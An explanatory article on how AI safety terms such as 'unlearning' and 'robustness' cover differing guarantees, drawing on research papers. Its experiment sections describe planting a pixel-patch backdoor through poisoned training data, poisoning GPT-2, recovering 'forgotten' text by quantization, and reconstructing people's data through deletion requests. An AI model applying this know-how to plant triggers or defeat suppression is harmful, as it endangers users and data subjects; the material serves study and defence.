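# How stretched technical terms in AI safety research hide mismatched guarantees

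## What does it mean for a technical term to carry a guarantee?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and much of it relies on a few technical terms, including "unlearning", "robustness", "red teaming" and "interpretability". Some of these terms began with a fairly exact meaning, while others never had one that everybody accepted. Each now covers several tasks, and success at one can be poor evidence of success at another. *Term drift* is the spread of a technical term to tasks whose guarantees differ from that of the task it first named.

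Suppose a company announces that it has "unlearned" a former customer's data from its chatbot. This could mean that the chatbot now behaves like one that never had the customer's records, or only that it declines to repeat them. To find out which, the customer has to ask what the company compared the chatbot with and how it checked.

### What the company could mean

A chatbot runs on a *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Training* adjusts the parameters until the model makes few errors on a collection of examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training from learning, which means doing better on the wider population of cases that the examples came from. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further, usually for a much shorter time, for instance to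 make it answer certain questions with "I don't know".

A trained model doesn't store the customer's records as separate rows, the way a database does. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by a large team of computer scientists and lawyers, points out that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example from a model's parameters. A company can instead take the records out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is often prohibitively expensive. The records to be removed are the *forget set*. The retrained model is the *reference model*, which the result of any cheaper method has to resemble. *Data deletion* then means making the existing model statistically indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from the reference model.

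*Output suppression* means stopping a model from producing certain content, regardless of what its parameters still encode. Fine-tuning the chatbot to refuse would count, and so would placing a filter between the chatbot and its users, which leaves the model unchanged.

Neither suppression nor deletion guarantees the other. If a company suppresses a phone number, the model's parameters may still encode it, and an unusual question may bring it out. If the company deletes the number, the retrained model still contains a good deal of information about phone numbers in general and, as Bogen and colleagues note, could produce that particular one anyway. They also imagine a worse case, in which a company completely removes one person's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of similar people. When a user types in the person's address and demographic details, the model still infers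 something about the person's health from the other people's records.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A claim's *guarantee* consists of the property said to hold, what it is compared with, the conditions under which it holds, and the evidence for it. The two readings of the company's announcement differ in all four.

| | Read as data deletion | Read as output suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The records no longer influence the model | The chatbot does not reveal the records |
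| Comparison | A reference model that never trained on them | The same chatbot before the change, or a written policy on what it may say |
| Conditions | This forget set, this training procedure, a stated tolerance | Stated kinds of question, from a stated kind of user |
| Evidence | A proof, or tests that try to tell the two models apart | Attempts to extract the records |

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", advises readers to look for the claimed guarantee and its reference baseline, which correspond roughly to the first two rows. The other two rows matter because claims with the same property and comparison can still differ greatly in value.

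The comparison is the easiest part to lose. Researchers usually test models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. They compare the resulting number, a *metric*, with a *baseline*, a result from some other model or method. WMDP, a benchmark common in safety work, consists of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber-security risks. Bogen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in which researchers score the original model on WMDP, apply a suppression method, and score the model again. The baseline is the original model's score. A large drop shows that something changed, but not that the model now resembles one that never trained on the material, since the procedure includes no such model.

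A low score can even be misleading. ROUGE, a common metric, measures how much of a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A chatbot that refuses every question about the customer can push the overlap towards zero. A model retrained without the records might still get part of the answer right by generalising from other data, and score higher. As Yoon and colleagues observe, the refusing chatbot then looks better at forgetting even though it is further from the retrained reference model.

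Conditions often take the form of a *threat model*, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do. An ordinary user can only type questions, while someone with a copy of the parameters can also fine-tune the model. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier experiments that recovered supposedly forgotten content through paraphrasing, a change of language or a small amount of extra fine-tuning. The claim "The chatbot does not reveal the records" may therefore be true for a user who asks directly but false for one who rephrases the question, and it has no definite truth value without a threat model.

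Evidence, finally, ranges from a mathematical proof to an afternoon of somebody typing questions. The announcement reads the same in both cases.

### Several senses, with and without damage

Many words have several senses and cause no trouble. A fashion house and a weather service both have models, and nobody confuses the two. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described where the trouble starts in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). His colleagues had taken to using "variable" as a grand word for "concept". Sartori saw no necessary harm in that, but he thought they deceived themselves when they supposed that "by *saying* variable we *have* a variable", meaning something that comes in degrees and that a researcher could measure.

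In AI research, the corresponding mistake is to treat a test result for one sense of a word as evidence for another. Triantafillou and colleagues give an example. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether particular examples were in a model's training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is some evidence of data deletion. *Behaviour removal* aims instead to make the model match one that never trained on any example of a dangerous behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. The attack can fail on every example in the forget set while the model keeps the behaviour, because it also learned it from other examples. Both aims are called "unlearning", so a researcher can easily report a failed attack as evidence of behaviour removal.

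This is a sound argument about what could happen, but it doesn't show how often it does happen. Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both wrote *position papers*, in which researchers argue for a view and choose examples to support it, rather than report new measurements as they would in an ordinary research paper. Yoon and colleagues' paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which uses *peer review*, in which other researchers read each submission and advise on whether to accept it. Acceptance of a position paper means that reviewers found the case worth hearing, not that its examples show how common the problem is.

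### Older descriptions of the problem

Sartori's article is also the source of the phrase *conceptual stretching*. Comparative politics had expanded to cover the whole world, which had about 80 states in 1946 and, Sartori expected, would have 150 before long. Scholars were describing all of them in a vocabulary that had grown out of Western politics, and the easy course was to apply the old words to more and more things.

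Sartori used a distinction from logic to explain what goes wrong when a word is stretched. The *extension* of a word is the set of things to which it applies. Its *intension* is the set of properties that a thing must have for the word to apply. An honest way to widen a word is to drop some of those properties. "Civil service" presupposes a modern state, "administration" presupposes less, and "staff" less again. Each successive term applies to more societies and implies less about them, but what it does imply stays exact. Stretching a word also widens its extension, but it blurs the intension, so nobody can tell which properties have been lost. Sartori's minimum test for a very broad concept was whether its users could say what it excludes. Theorists who analysed all politics in terms of "groups" failed this test because they never said what a group was not.

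Researchers could widen "unlearning" honestly by agreeing that it covers any intervention that makes specified content less influential or less likely to appear, and saying openly that the word no longer implies a comparison with a retrained model. The company's announcement would then be true on either reading, but it would promise very little. The stretched use still suggests retraining but no longer requires the comparison. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers now commonly class output filters as machine unlearning, although a filter changes nothing in the model. The stretched use therefore also does badly on Sartori's test, because if a filter counts as unlearning, it is hard to name a restriction on a chatbot that doesn't.

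Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a different kind of word in a 1998 talk, *CONSCIOUSNESS IS A BIG SUITCASE*, which called most words for the mind "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". *Part IV. CONSCIOUSNESS* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, examines one such word through the example of Joan, who hears a car while crossing a road, hesitates, sprints, and later thinks about the risk she took. The chapter lists 27 separate things Joan did, including noticing, planning, remembering and imagining what her friends would think, instead of asking how conscious she was. There is no reason to expect a single mechanism behind them all.

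Minsky considered suitcase words useful in daily life and warned that strict definitions "can make things worse" while the underlying ideas are still unsettled. That warning applies somewhat to "interpretability", since researchers still disagree about what they are looking for, but less to "unlearning", which had an exact definition before the word spread.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) extended these worries to machine learning. They sorted misused language into suggestive definitions, overloaded terminology, and suitcase words.

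A suggestive definition gives a technical object an everyday name, which can lead readers to assume the object has properties that nobody has argued for. In a 1976 memo, the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called the main loop of a program "understand". He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether anybody still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Alex Turner, a co-author of the paper by Triantafillou and colleagues, quotes the memo in *danger of suggestive terminology* and extends the criticism to current words such as "reward" and "agent". Turner grants that some of these terms are useful. Using a loaded word also doesn't prove that someone has reasoned badly.

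Overloading a technical term means giving a second meaning to a word that already has a precise one. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is "deconvolution". A convolution blends neighbouring values in a signal or an image, and deconvolution originally meant reversing that to recover the original. Deep learning researchers began using the word for a different operation, the transposed convolution, after over-generalising from a paper that did concern deconvolution. One later paper used "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to avoid confusion. This overloading is a nuisance for readers, but it seems unlikely to lead anyone to trust an unsafe system.

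Lipton and Steinhardt class "generalization" as a suitcase word, a term that carries several meanings. It can mean doing well on fresh examples of the same kind as the training data, doing well on a different population, or carrying over from an experiment to the real world. A good test score supports only the first sense, and they say that mixing the senses leads people to overestimate current systems. One example they discuss is a skin-cancer classifier billed as "dermatologist-level". It had low error on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, but the test left out the changing and unfamiliar circumstances that dermatologists have to cope with.

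Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their paper for a workshop of debates. They took their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students, and said they could only speculate about whether the habits were becoming more common. Their paper is good evidence that careful people misuse terms, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### What a complaint about terminology has to prove

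Someone who objects to a stretched term may be claiming that the term has several senses, that people have used evidence about one sense to support claims about another, or that doing so caused harm. These claims are easy to confuse, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

Comparing a term's definitions is enough to show that it has several senses. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression in unlearning, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, likewise separates methods intended to remove from methods intended to suppress. Triantafillou and colleagues instead distinguish removing the influence of given examples from removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) already uses this distinction to sort benchmarks. Because the two distinctions differ, "unlearning" must have more than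 two senses.

Showing that evidence has been misapplied takes more work. A critic must identify a particular claim and the test offered in its support, then show that a model could pass the test and still violate the claim. Experiments can show this. Triantafillou and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues of methods for removing corrupted training data. Methods built for developers who have found all the bad examples failed badly when the developer had found only some of them, so success in the first setting was not evidence of success in the second. To show that such misapplication is common, someone would have to count cases in a sample of papers.

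Showing that a stretched term did harm also requires evidence that it caused the harm. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a European Parliament report that considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware", and they think human-sounding language in research papers was probably partly to blame. They may be right, but they don't show how any paper influenced the report. They are more guarded about the boom in chatbot start-ups, and concede that investors' interest may just as easily have encouraged the loose language as resulted from it. A convincing case would identify somebody who relied on the wrong evidence and give reason to think that they would otherwise have acted differently. For example, the company's former customer might have dropped a formal deletion request because of the announcement, when the company had only taught the chatbot to refuse.

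## What did "unlearning" first promise, and what else is now called unlearning?

The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, for the fairly narrow task of reversing the effect of particular training examples on a trained system. Bogen and colleagues point to a paper that had already called this task "decremental learning" more than a decade earlier.

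Cao and Yang gave several reasons for wanting unlearning. Users may worry about their privacy, an attacker may have slipped bad examples into a malware detector's training data, or the data may just be wrong. A member of their lab once lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the TV show "Jeopardy!", and his phone kept showing him news about the show after he deleted the search.

Cao and Yang used the same test of success in every case. They called unlearning *complete* if the unlearned system gave the same prediction as a system retrained without the data, for every possible input. They estimated completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems agreed. The unlearned system had to match the retrained one even when the retrained one was wrong.

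Cao and Yang's method suited systems that use their training examples only to compute a few totals. A simple malware detector, for instance, counts how many malicious and how many harmless programs contain a certain feature. To unlearn one program, the developer subtracts it from the counts and recalculates. For one such detector, retraining took more than a day and unlearning took less than a second, and the two resulting detectors agreed on every test input. For systems that learn step by step, such as neural networks, they proposed removing the example and continuing to train from the system's current state. They could prove completeness for these systems only under assumptions about where the training would settle.

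Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They started from an email in which UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, told researchers that some of those participants had withdrawn. Write $A(D)$ for the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, and $D_{-i}$ for the dataset without record $i$. A deletion operation $R_A$ takes the data, the trained model and the number of the record, and returns a model such that

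$$R_A(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i}).$$

The symbol $=_d$ means "equal in distribution". Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore requires any given model to be exactly as likely to result from deletion as from retraining. Later papers call this *exact unlearning* and apply it to a whole forget set instead of a single record.

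Ginart and colleagues point out that every training algorithm trivially supports exact deletion, because the developer can always retrain without the deleted record, but retraining takes a lot of computation. For a method that sorts data points into groups around central points, they cut the computation needed for deletion more than a hundredfold, on average over six datasets. One of their two algorithms rounds the central points to a grid, so removing a record usually doesn't move them at all. If a check shows that the removal would move them, the algorithm retrains.

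### Approximate deletion

Exact equality is rarely attainable for a large neural network, so most researchers accept a near match. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, an algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every $R$,

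$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

- $S$ is the forget set, and $A(D \setminus S)$ is a model retrained on everything except the forget set.
- $U$ is the unlearning algorithm, which starts from the original model $A(D)$ and has access to the forget set and the training data.
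- $R$ is any collection of possible models, for example all those that answer a certain question correctly.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and $\delta$ (delta) adds a small fixed allowance.

Suppose 20% of retraining runs would produce a model that answers the question correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so the unlearning algorithm must produce such a model between roughly 17% and 23% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

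Yoon and colleagues allow other measures of distance, including ones that compare only the models' answers to a chosen set of prompts, as long as the comparison is with the retrained model. All of these definitions require the model to lose whatever it gained from training on the forget set, which is sometimes nothing. A model can therefore satisfy them without failing on those examples.

Retraining a large language model is too expensive for a developer to do for each deletion request, let alone often enough to estimate a distribution. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all the methods with proofs were developed for simpler systems and don't carry over easily. Yoon and colleagues accept that the cost is often prohibitive but say this doesn't change what the claim means. They suggest that developers use a stand-in for the reference model, such as a smaller model retrained from scratch or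 the last copy saved before the forget set entered training, and state plainly what it fails to represent. This seems right, since a developer who can't run the full comparison can still say so.

Exact deletion is possible in a fairly large model if the developer prepares for it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during a stretch of further training, then replayed it with the unwanted examples blanked out. When a random 5% of the examples were deleted this way from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separately run reference model bit for bit. But replay can't help a developer who kept no such records. It also saves little computation when the deletions lie far apart, since it has to start before the earliest one. If 50 examples sit at random points in a training run, the earliest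 comes on average about 2% of the way in.

The same experiments show that "the model retrained without the forget set" can mean more than one model. A developer can leave gaps where the deleted examples were, or regroup the remaining examples into new batches. These two procedures gave different parameters in all four deletion requests that Abdullah X tried on a smaller model. Anyone claiming bit-exact deletion therefore has to specify which retraining procedure the result matches.

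### How the word spread to language models

The early systems mostly chose from a fixed list of answers, such as "malicious" or "harmless". A generative model can produce text or pictures that nobody anticipated, and Bogen and colleagues trace the broader use of "unlearning" to this difference. People began to care about a model's outputs as well as its training data. Researchers now write about unlearning toxic language, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted, the Harry Potter books, and the styles of particular artists.

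Some of these targets still come with a list of documents. The text of the Harry Potter novels, for example, works well as a forget set. Other targets have no natural boundary, so someone has to decide what they include, and retraining cannot settle that. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget how to help with bomb-making should forget only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France?

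Researchers who work on language models also tend to start from a large model whose training data they don't control. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the examples these researchers supply as a forget set may never have been in the training data. In that case, there is nothing to delete under the original definition.

Deleting training data is a poor way to control a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs that happened to include him. It can still produce Mickey Mouse on request. Some people therefore doubt that a model retrained without the deleted data is the right standard, since it may have learned the unwanted content from other sources. Yoon and colleagues don't consider this a failure. They hold that if the same fact appears in data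 the developer may keep, the altered model should continue to state it, and a company that wants the fact withheld regardless should say that it wants output suppression. This position is consistent, but it does little for someone whose phone number appears on a dozen websites when the forget set covers only one of them.

Output suppression requires a filter that can recognise what it blocks, such as pictures of Spiderman. The system as a whole therefore still holds information about Spiderman, even if its image generator has lost it.

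### Deleting examples and removing a behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish data deletion from behaviour removal, and the same notation can express the difference. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be the set of all training examples of some behaviour, and let the forget set $S$ be a representative part of it. Data deletion aims to match $A(D \setminus S)$, and behaviour removal aims to match $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for behaviour removal, because learning generalises beyond the examples, and its reverse should too. If the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, the two aims are the same.

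They differ most when the model has memorised nothing. The memorisation score of a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $f$ is a model drawn at random from the possible results of training. The score measures how much more often a model gives the example its label because it trained on that very example. Take a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". Models that trained on it may well repeat the label, while models that didn't will almost never call it a chair, so the score is high. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat", the score is close to zero, because a model can learn about cats from all the other photographs.

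An unlearning algorithm may successfully delete an ordinary photograph of a cat by returning the model unchanged, because the model already behaves like one retrained without the photograph. Removing the concept of a cat from the same model would require a large change.

A low memorisation score isn't quite enough for this. The example must also have little effect on how the model treats *other* examples. The number of records matters too, since a thousand records can together have an effect that none of them has alone. A model trained with differential privacy already meets the approximate deletion standard for any one record, but for $k$ records the usual bound loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$.

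Behaviour removal is harder to define and verify than data deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues offer their definition as a sketch and concede that listing every example of a behaviour may be impossible in practice. A very general ability, such as detecting edges in a picture, may have no sensible list of examples. Without the list, nobody can build the reference model, so a claim of behaviour removal has to rest on indirect tests.

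Yoon and colleagues use *derived capability* for a skill or habit that plausibly comes from the forget set but extends beyond its contents. They imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a competitor's model. The company's model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to delete the solutions, a model that only declines to repeat them keeps that improvement. The retraining standard requires removing the improvement too, unless the model would have reached it without those solutions. A tester would need new problems to check whether the improvement remains. The company may want an algorithm that preserves it, but such an algorithm does not perform data deletion.

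### Five other uses

Yoon and colleagues list five other things that papers on language models call unlearning. The categories overlap, and one product may combine several.

*Likelihood suppression* lowers the probability that the model assigns to certain outputs. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make each example more probable, and a common technique called gradient ascent does the reverse. The lost probability shifts to other outputs. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which it shifted to paraphrases, so the model stopped producing the forbidden sentence but still gave the information.

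*Representation obfuscation* makes a model confused about a chosen subject. It disturbs the numbers the model computes between question and answer, or trains the model to spread its probability evenly over many answers. A model retrained without data on that subject needn't be confused, and may confidently give an answer it has inferred from other data.

*Knowledge editing* replaces one answer with another. For example, a developer might train a model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which is closer to teaching it a falsehood than to removing a fact.

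*Refusal* means training the model to say "I don't know" or to decline when a question touches the subject.

*Inference-time interventions* do not change the model's parameters and act only while the model runs. They include filters on questions and answers, hidden instructions in the prompt, and limits on which words the model may choose next. A person who obtains a copy of the parameters can run the model without the filters.

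All five are forms of output suppression. Papers can be hard to sort into these groups. For example, in 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues classify this work by its method, as knowledge editing, because it trained the model on replacement answers. Triantafillou and colleagues call it untraining because its aim was to make the model forget a specific set of copyrighted texts.

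### One test, four models

In an invented example, a language model has trained on 1,000 documents about a subject, and 50 of them are in the forget set. It correctly answers 80% of four-option multiple-choice questions on the subject. A model retrained without the 50 documents scores 79%. A model retrained without any of the 1,000 scores 25%, the score expected from guessing. The original model, after further training to refuse such questions, scores 0%.

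| Model | Score | Data deletion | Behaviour removal | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 80% | Nearly, as far as this test can tell | No | No |
| Retrained without the 50 | 79% | Yes, by definition | No | No |
| Retrained without all 1,000 | 25% | No | Yes, by definition | Depends on the policy |
| Trained to refuse | 0% | No | No | Yes, for these questions |

The unchanged model scores within one point of the retrained model, which is the standard for data deletion. It may still fail that standard, because one of the 50 documents might contain a phone number that the model has memorised and the test doesn't cover. But the result does show that a successful deletion can leave the score almost unchanged. If the model had instead learned from the 50 documents a method that it used throughout the subject, the retrained model might have scored 50%, and the unchanged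 model would clearly have failed.

The model retrained without all 1,000 documents is free of the 50 documents' influence, but it fails the test for data deletion because it also lacks the influence of the 950 that the developer was supposed to keep. Whether it meets a suppression policy depends on the policy's wording, because the model can't help anybody reliably but still answers, and a quarter of its answers are right.

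A model that knows nothing about the subject and has to pick one of four options will be right about 25% of the time. A score of 0% is further from ignorance, because the model must be declining to answer or avoiding the correct option.

Even a score of exactly 25% wouldn't distinguish the model from one never trained on the subject. Representation obfuscation could produce the same score by scrambling how the model processes these questions.

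### Experiments in which the guarantees come apart

Several groups have run real versions of this comparison. Their results show that evidence for one guarantee can mislead people about another. They don't show how often this has happened or whether it caused harm.

The earlier example of partly discovered corruption comes from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, they took a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, added a patch of white pixels to 500 of them, and gave all 500 the same label. A model trained on such data puts almost any picture with the patch into that class. The patch thus acts as a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that an attacker can use later. They then supposed that the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the altered pictures, and tried several unlearning methods, including retraining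 from scratch without the ones found.

Retraining did not improve results on pictures with the patch as long as the developer had found less than 80% of the altered examples. A little over a hundred remaining altered examples among 50,000 were enough to preserve the backdoor. In this case the retrained model satisfies data deletion perfectly, because it is the reference model, but it fails completely at behaviour removal.

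One method did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the altered pictures identified. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. It also lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later modified the method in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy in their own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method did nothing when the tampering consisted of swapped labels between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the backdoor relied heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many.

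Goel and colleagues said that retraining stops being the gold standard when some of the corrupted data remain undiscovered. Triantafillou and colleagues later extended this point from corrupted data to behaviours and concepts in general. They write that the literature had not yet observed the distinction between untraining and unlearning, which gives Goel and colleagues slightly too little credit.

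In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) made the task easier by giving the unlearning methods every poisoned example. In that setting, deleting the data also removes the behaviour it caused, so full retraining without those examples solves the problem. The researchers tested eight methods that could use up to 10% of the original training computation. They tried them on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model that is small by current standards, which had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

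The methods varied widely in how well they undid an attack meant to lower general accuracy. A classifier trained with 1,250 poisoned pictures got 69.6% of test pictures right, while a retrained one got 89.2%. Continuing to train the poisoned classifier on the clean data, much as Cao and Yang had proposed for systems that learn step by step, raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Retraining only its last few layers instead lowered its accuracy to 43.3%, and two other methods left it at 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. But continued training typically failed against attacks on particular test pictures, so a developer who had checked only general accuracy would have trusted it too much.

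Pawelczyk and colleagues also examined the usual check for data deletion, the membership inference attack. They added faint random noise to some of the training examples and kept a copy of it. If a model still carries traces of those examples, its internal responses correlate with the stored noise; otherwise they don't. Most of the methods looked successful under the standard membership attack, but the noise check found traces after every one. A failed membership attack is therefore weak evidence even for data deletion, the guarantee it was designed to test. The noise check is limited too, because the tester must add the noise before training begins.

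Poisoned data may be harder to unlearn than ordinary data such as a customer's purchase history. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, so methods that use less computation stop before they can move it back. They found some support for this in simpler models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied how compressing a model affects text it has supposedly forgotten. *Quantization* stores each parameter with fewer digits, and people routinely use it to save memory, without intending to recover anything. The researchers tested six methods based on likelihood suppression on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the altered models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant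 to lose. After compression to four bits per parameter, they kept 83%.

This happens mostly because of rounding. To avoid damaging the rest of the model, these methods change each parameter very little. If a method moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. When this happens to most parameters, the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes confined to the most relevant parts of the model. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the choice of settings.

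A model that had never trained on the novels would have no such knowledge for rounding to bring back. The uncompressed models could therefore pass a test of output suppression and still be far from data deletion. Whether that matters depends on what was promised. A company that runs only the uncompressed model on its own computers may have kept a promise about outputs. A company that releases the parameters can't assume the outputs will stay suppressed after a user rounds those parameters to save memory.

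### Retraining and the people who stay

All of these experiments treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal. But *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for deletion.

Their simplest example is a median. Suppose five people hold the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a system publishes the median, 30. Alice, who holds 50, asks for deletion. Four values remain, and the system now publishes 20, taking the lower of the middle two as the median. Alice has learned someone else's value, which she couldn't have done without deleting her own. Deletion was already known to be able to expose the person who leaves, since anyone who sees a published total before and after can subtract, but in this example it exposes someone who stayed.

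A median reveals somebody's exact value even without deletions, so the leak might come from the median itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a system can perform once with strong privacy. Roughly, the system counts how often each value occurs and reports how many of these counts leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. An attacker first contributes many copies of every possible value, using a multiple of three each time, then picks some values and deletes two copies of each. The count for a chosen value now leaves remainder 1 if nobody else holds that value and remainder 2 if one other person does, so the new report reveals how many of the chosen values occur in other people's data. By repeating this with different choices, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of that data, even if each report is slightly inaccurate.

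That version requires the attacker to own far more records than everyone else combined. With a more elaborate task, the number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. The result proves that such tasks exist by constructing one for the purpose. It doesn't directly apply to language models, where an attacker would also need to see a fresh model after each deletion.

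Ginart and colleagues observed that a system that publishes its whole dataset could still support perfect deletion, so the retraining standard never guaranteed confidentiality. Cohen and colleagues propose a separate guarantee, under which someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions learns nothing more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted records already reveal. A company could satisfy that guarantee by ignoring every deletion request, so it would also have to promise data deletion.

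## What do the different meanings of "robustness" guarantee?

"Unlearning" had an exact definition before the word spread, but machine learning researchers have never all shared one for "robustness". *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) analysed 560 papers and called the notion "ill-defined", because each subfield approaches it from its own point of view. The meaning is still widening, and the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) even counts a language model's ability to flag its own false statements as part of robustness.

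Four uses of "robustness" matter most for safety. A researcher who calls a model robust may have proved that no small change to an input can alter the model's prediction. Or they may have attacked the model with known methods and counted how often it still answered correctly. They may also have measured its average accuracy on data from a new source, such as another hospital. With a language model, they often mean that it withstands *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce output its developer has forbidden.

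| Use | What should hold | For which inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | The prediction stays the same | Every change up to a stated size | A proof |
| Accuracy under attack | The prediction stays correct | The changes that particular attacks found | Test results |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Average accuracy stays high | Data from a new source | Test results on a sample of that data |
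| Jailbreak resistance | The model produces no forbidden output | Any prompt that the threat model allows | Attempts to elicit such output |

### Worst cases and averages

Researchers score a prediction with a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Let $P$ be the population from which a model $f$ normally receives inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and suppose an adversary may add a change $\delta$ of size at most $r$ to any input. The worst-case loss is

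$$L_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over inputs, and the maximum means that each input counts at its most damaging change. For a new population $Q$, such as pictures from a different camera, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)\right].$$

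*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) describes both kinds of robustness side by side, in a version that averages over many possible new populations.

A model can have a low value of one loss and a high value of the other. Suppose a classifier reads the road sign in every daylight photograph correctly, whatever change of size $r$ an adversary makes, so its worst-case loss is 0. It may still misread every photograph taken in snow, because these differ from any daylight photograph by far more than $r$, and its average loss on them would then be 1.

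The reverse can happen too. A second classifier labels 99% of snowy photographs correctly, so its average loss on them is 0.01. But for each daylight photograph, a specially chosen change, too faint to see, makes the classifier mislabel it. Its worst-case loss is therefore 1, and a test on ordinary photographs won't reveal this, because a camera almost never produces those exact changes.

The average loss on $Q$ can't exceed the worst-case loss if every example in $Q$ is an example from $P$ that has moved by at most $r$ and kept its label. Most natural changes, such as new weather or a new hospital, are much larger than $r$.

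### What a certificate covers

*Randomized smoothing* can give any image classifier a provable guarantee. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common answer. A slightly altered picture produces nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change by much.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change. They proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

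$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the top answer's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

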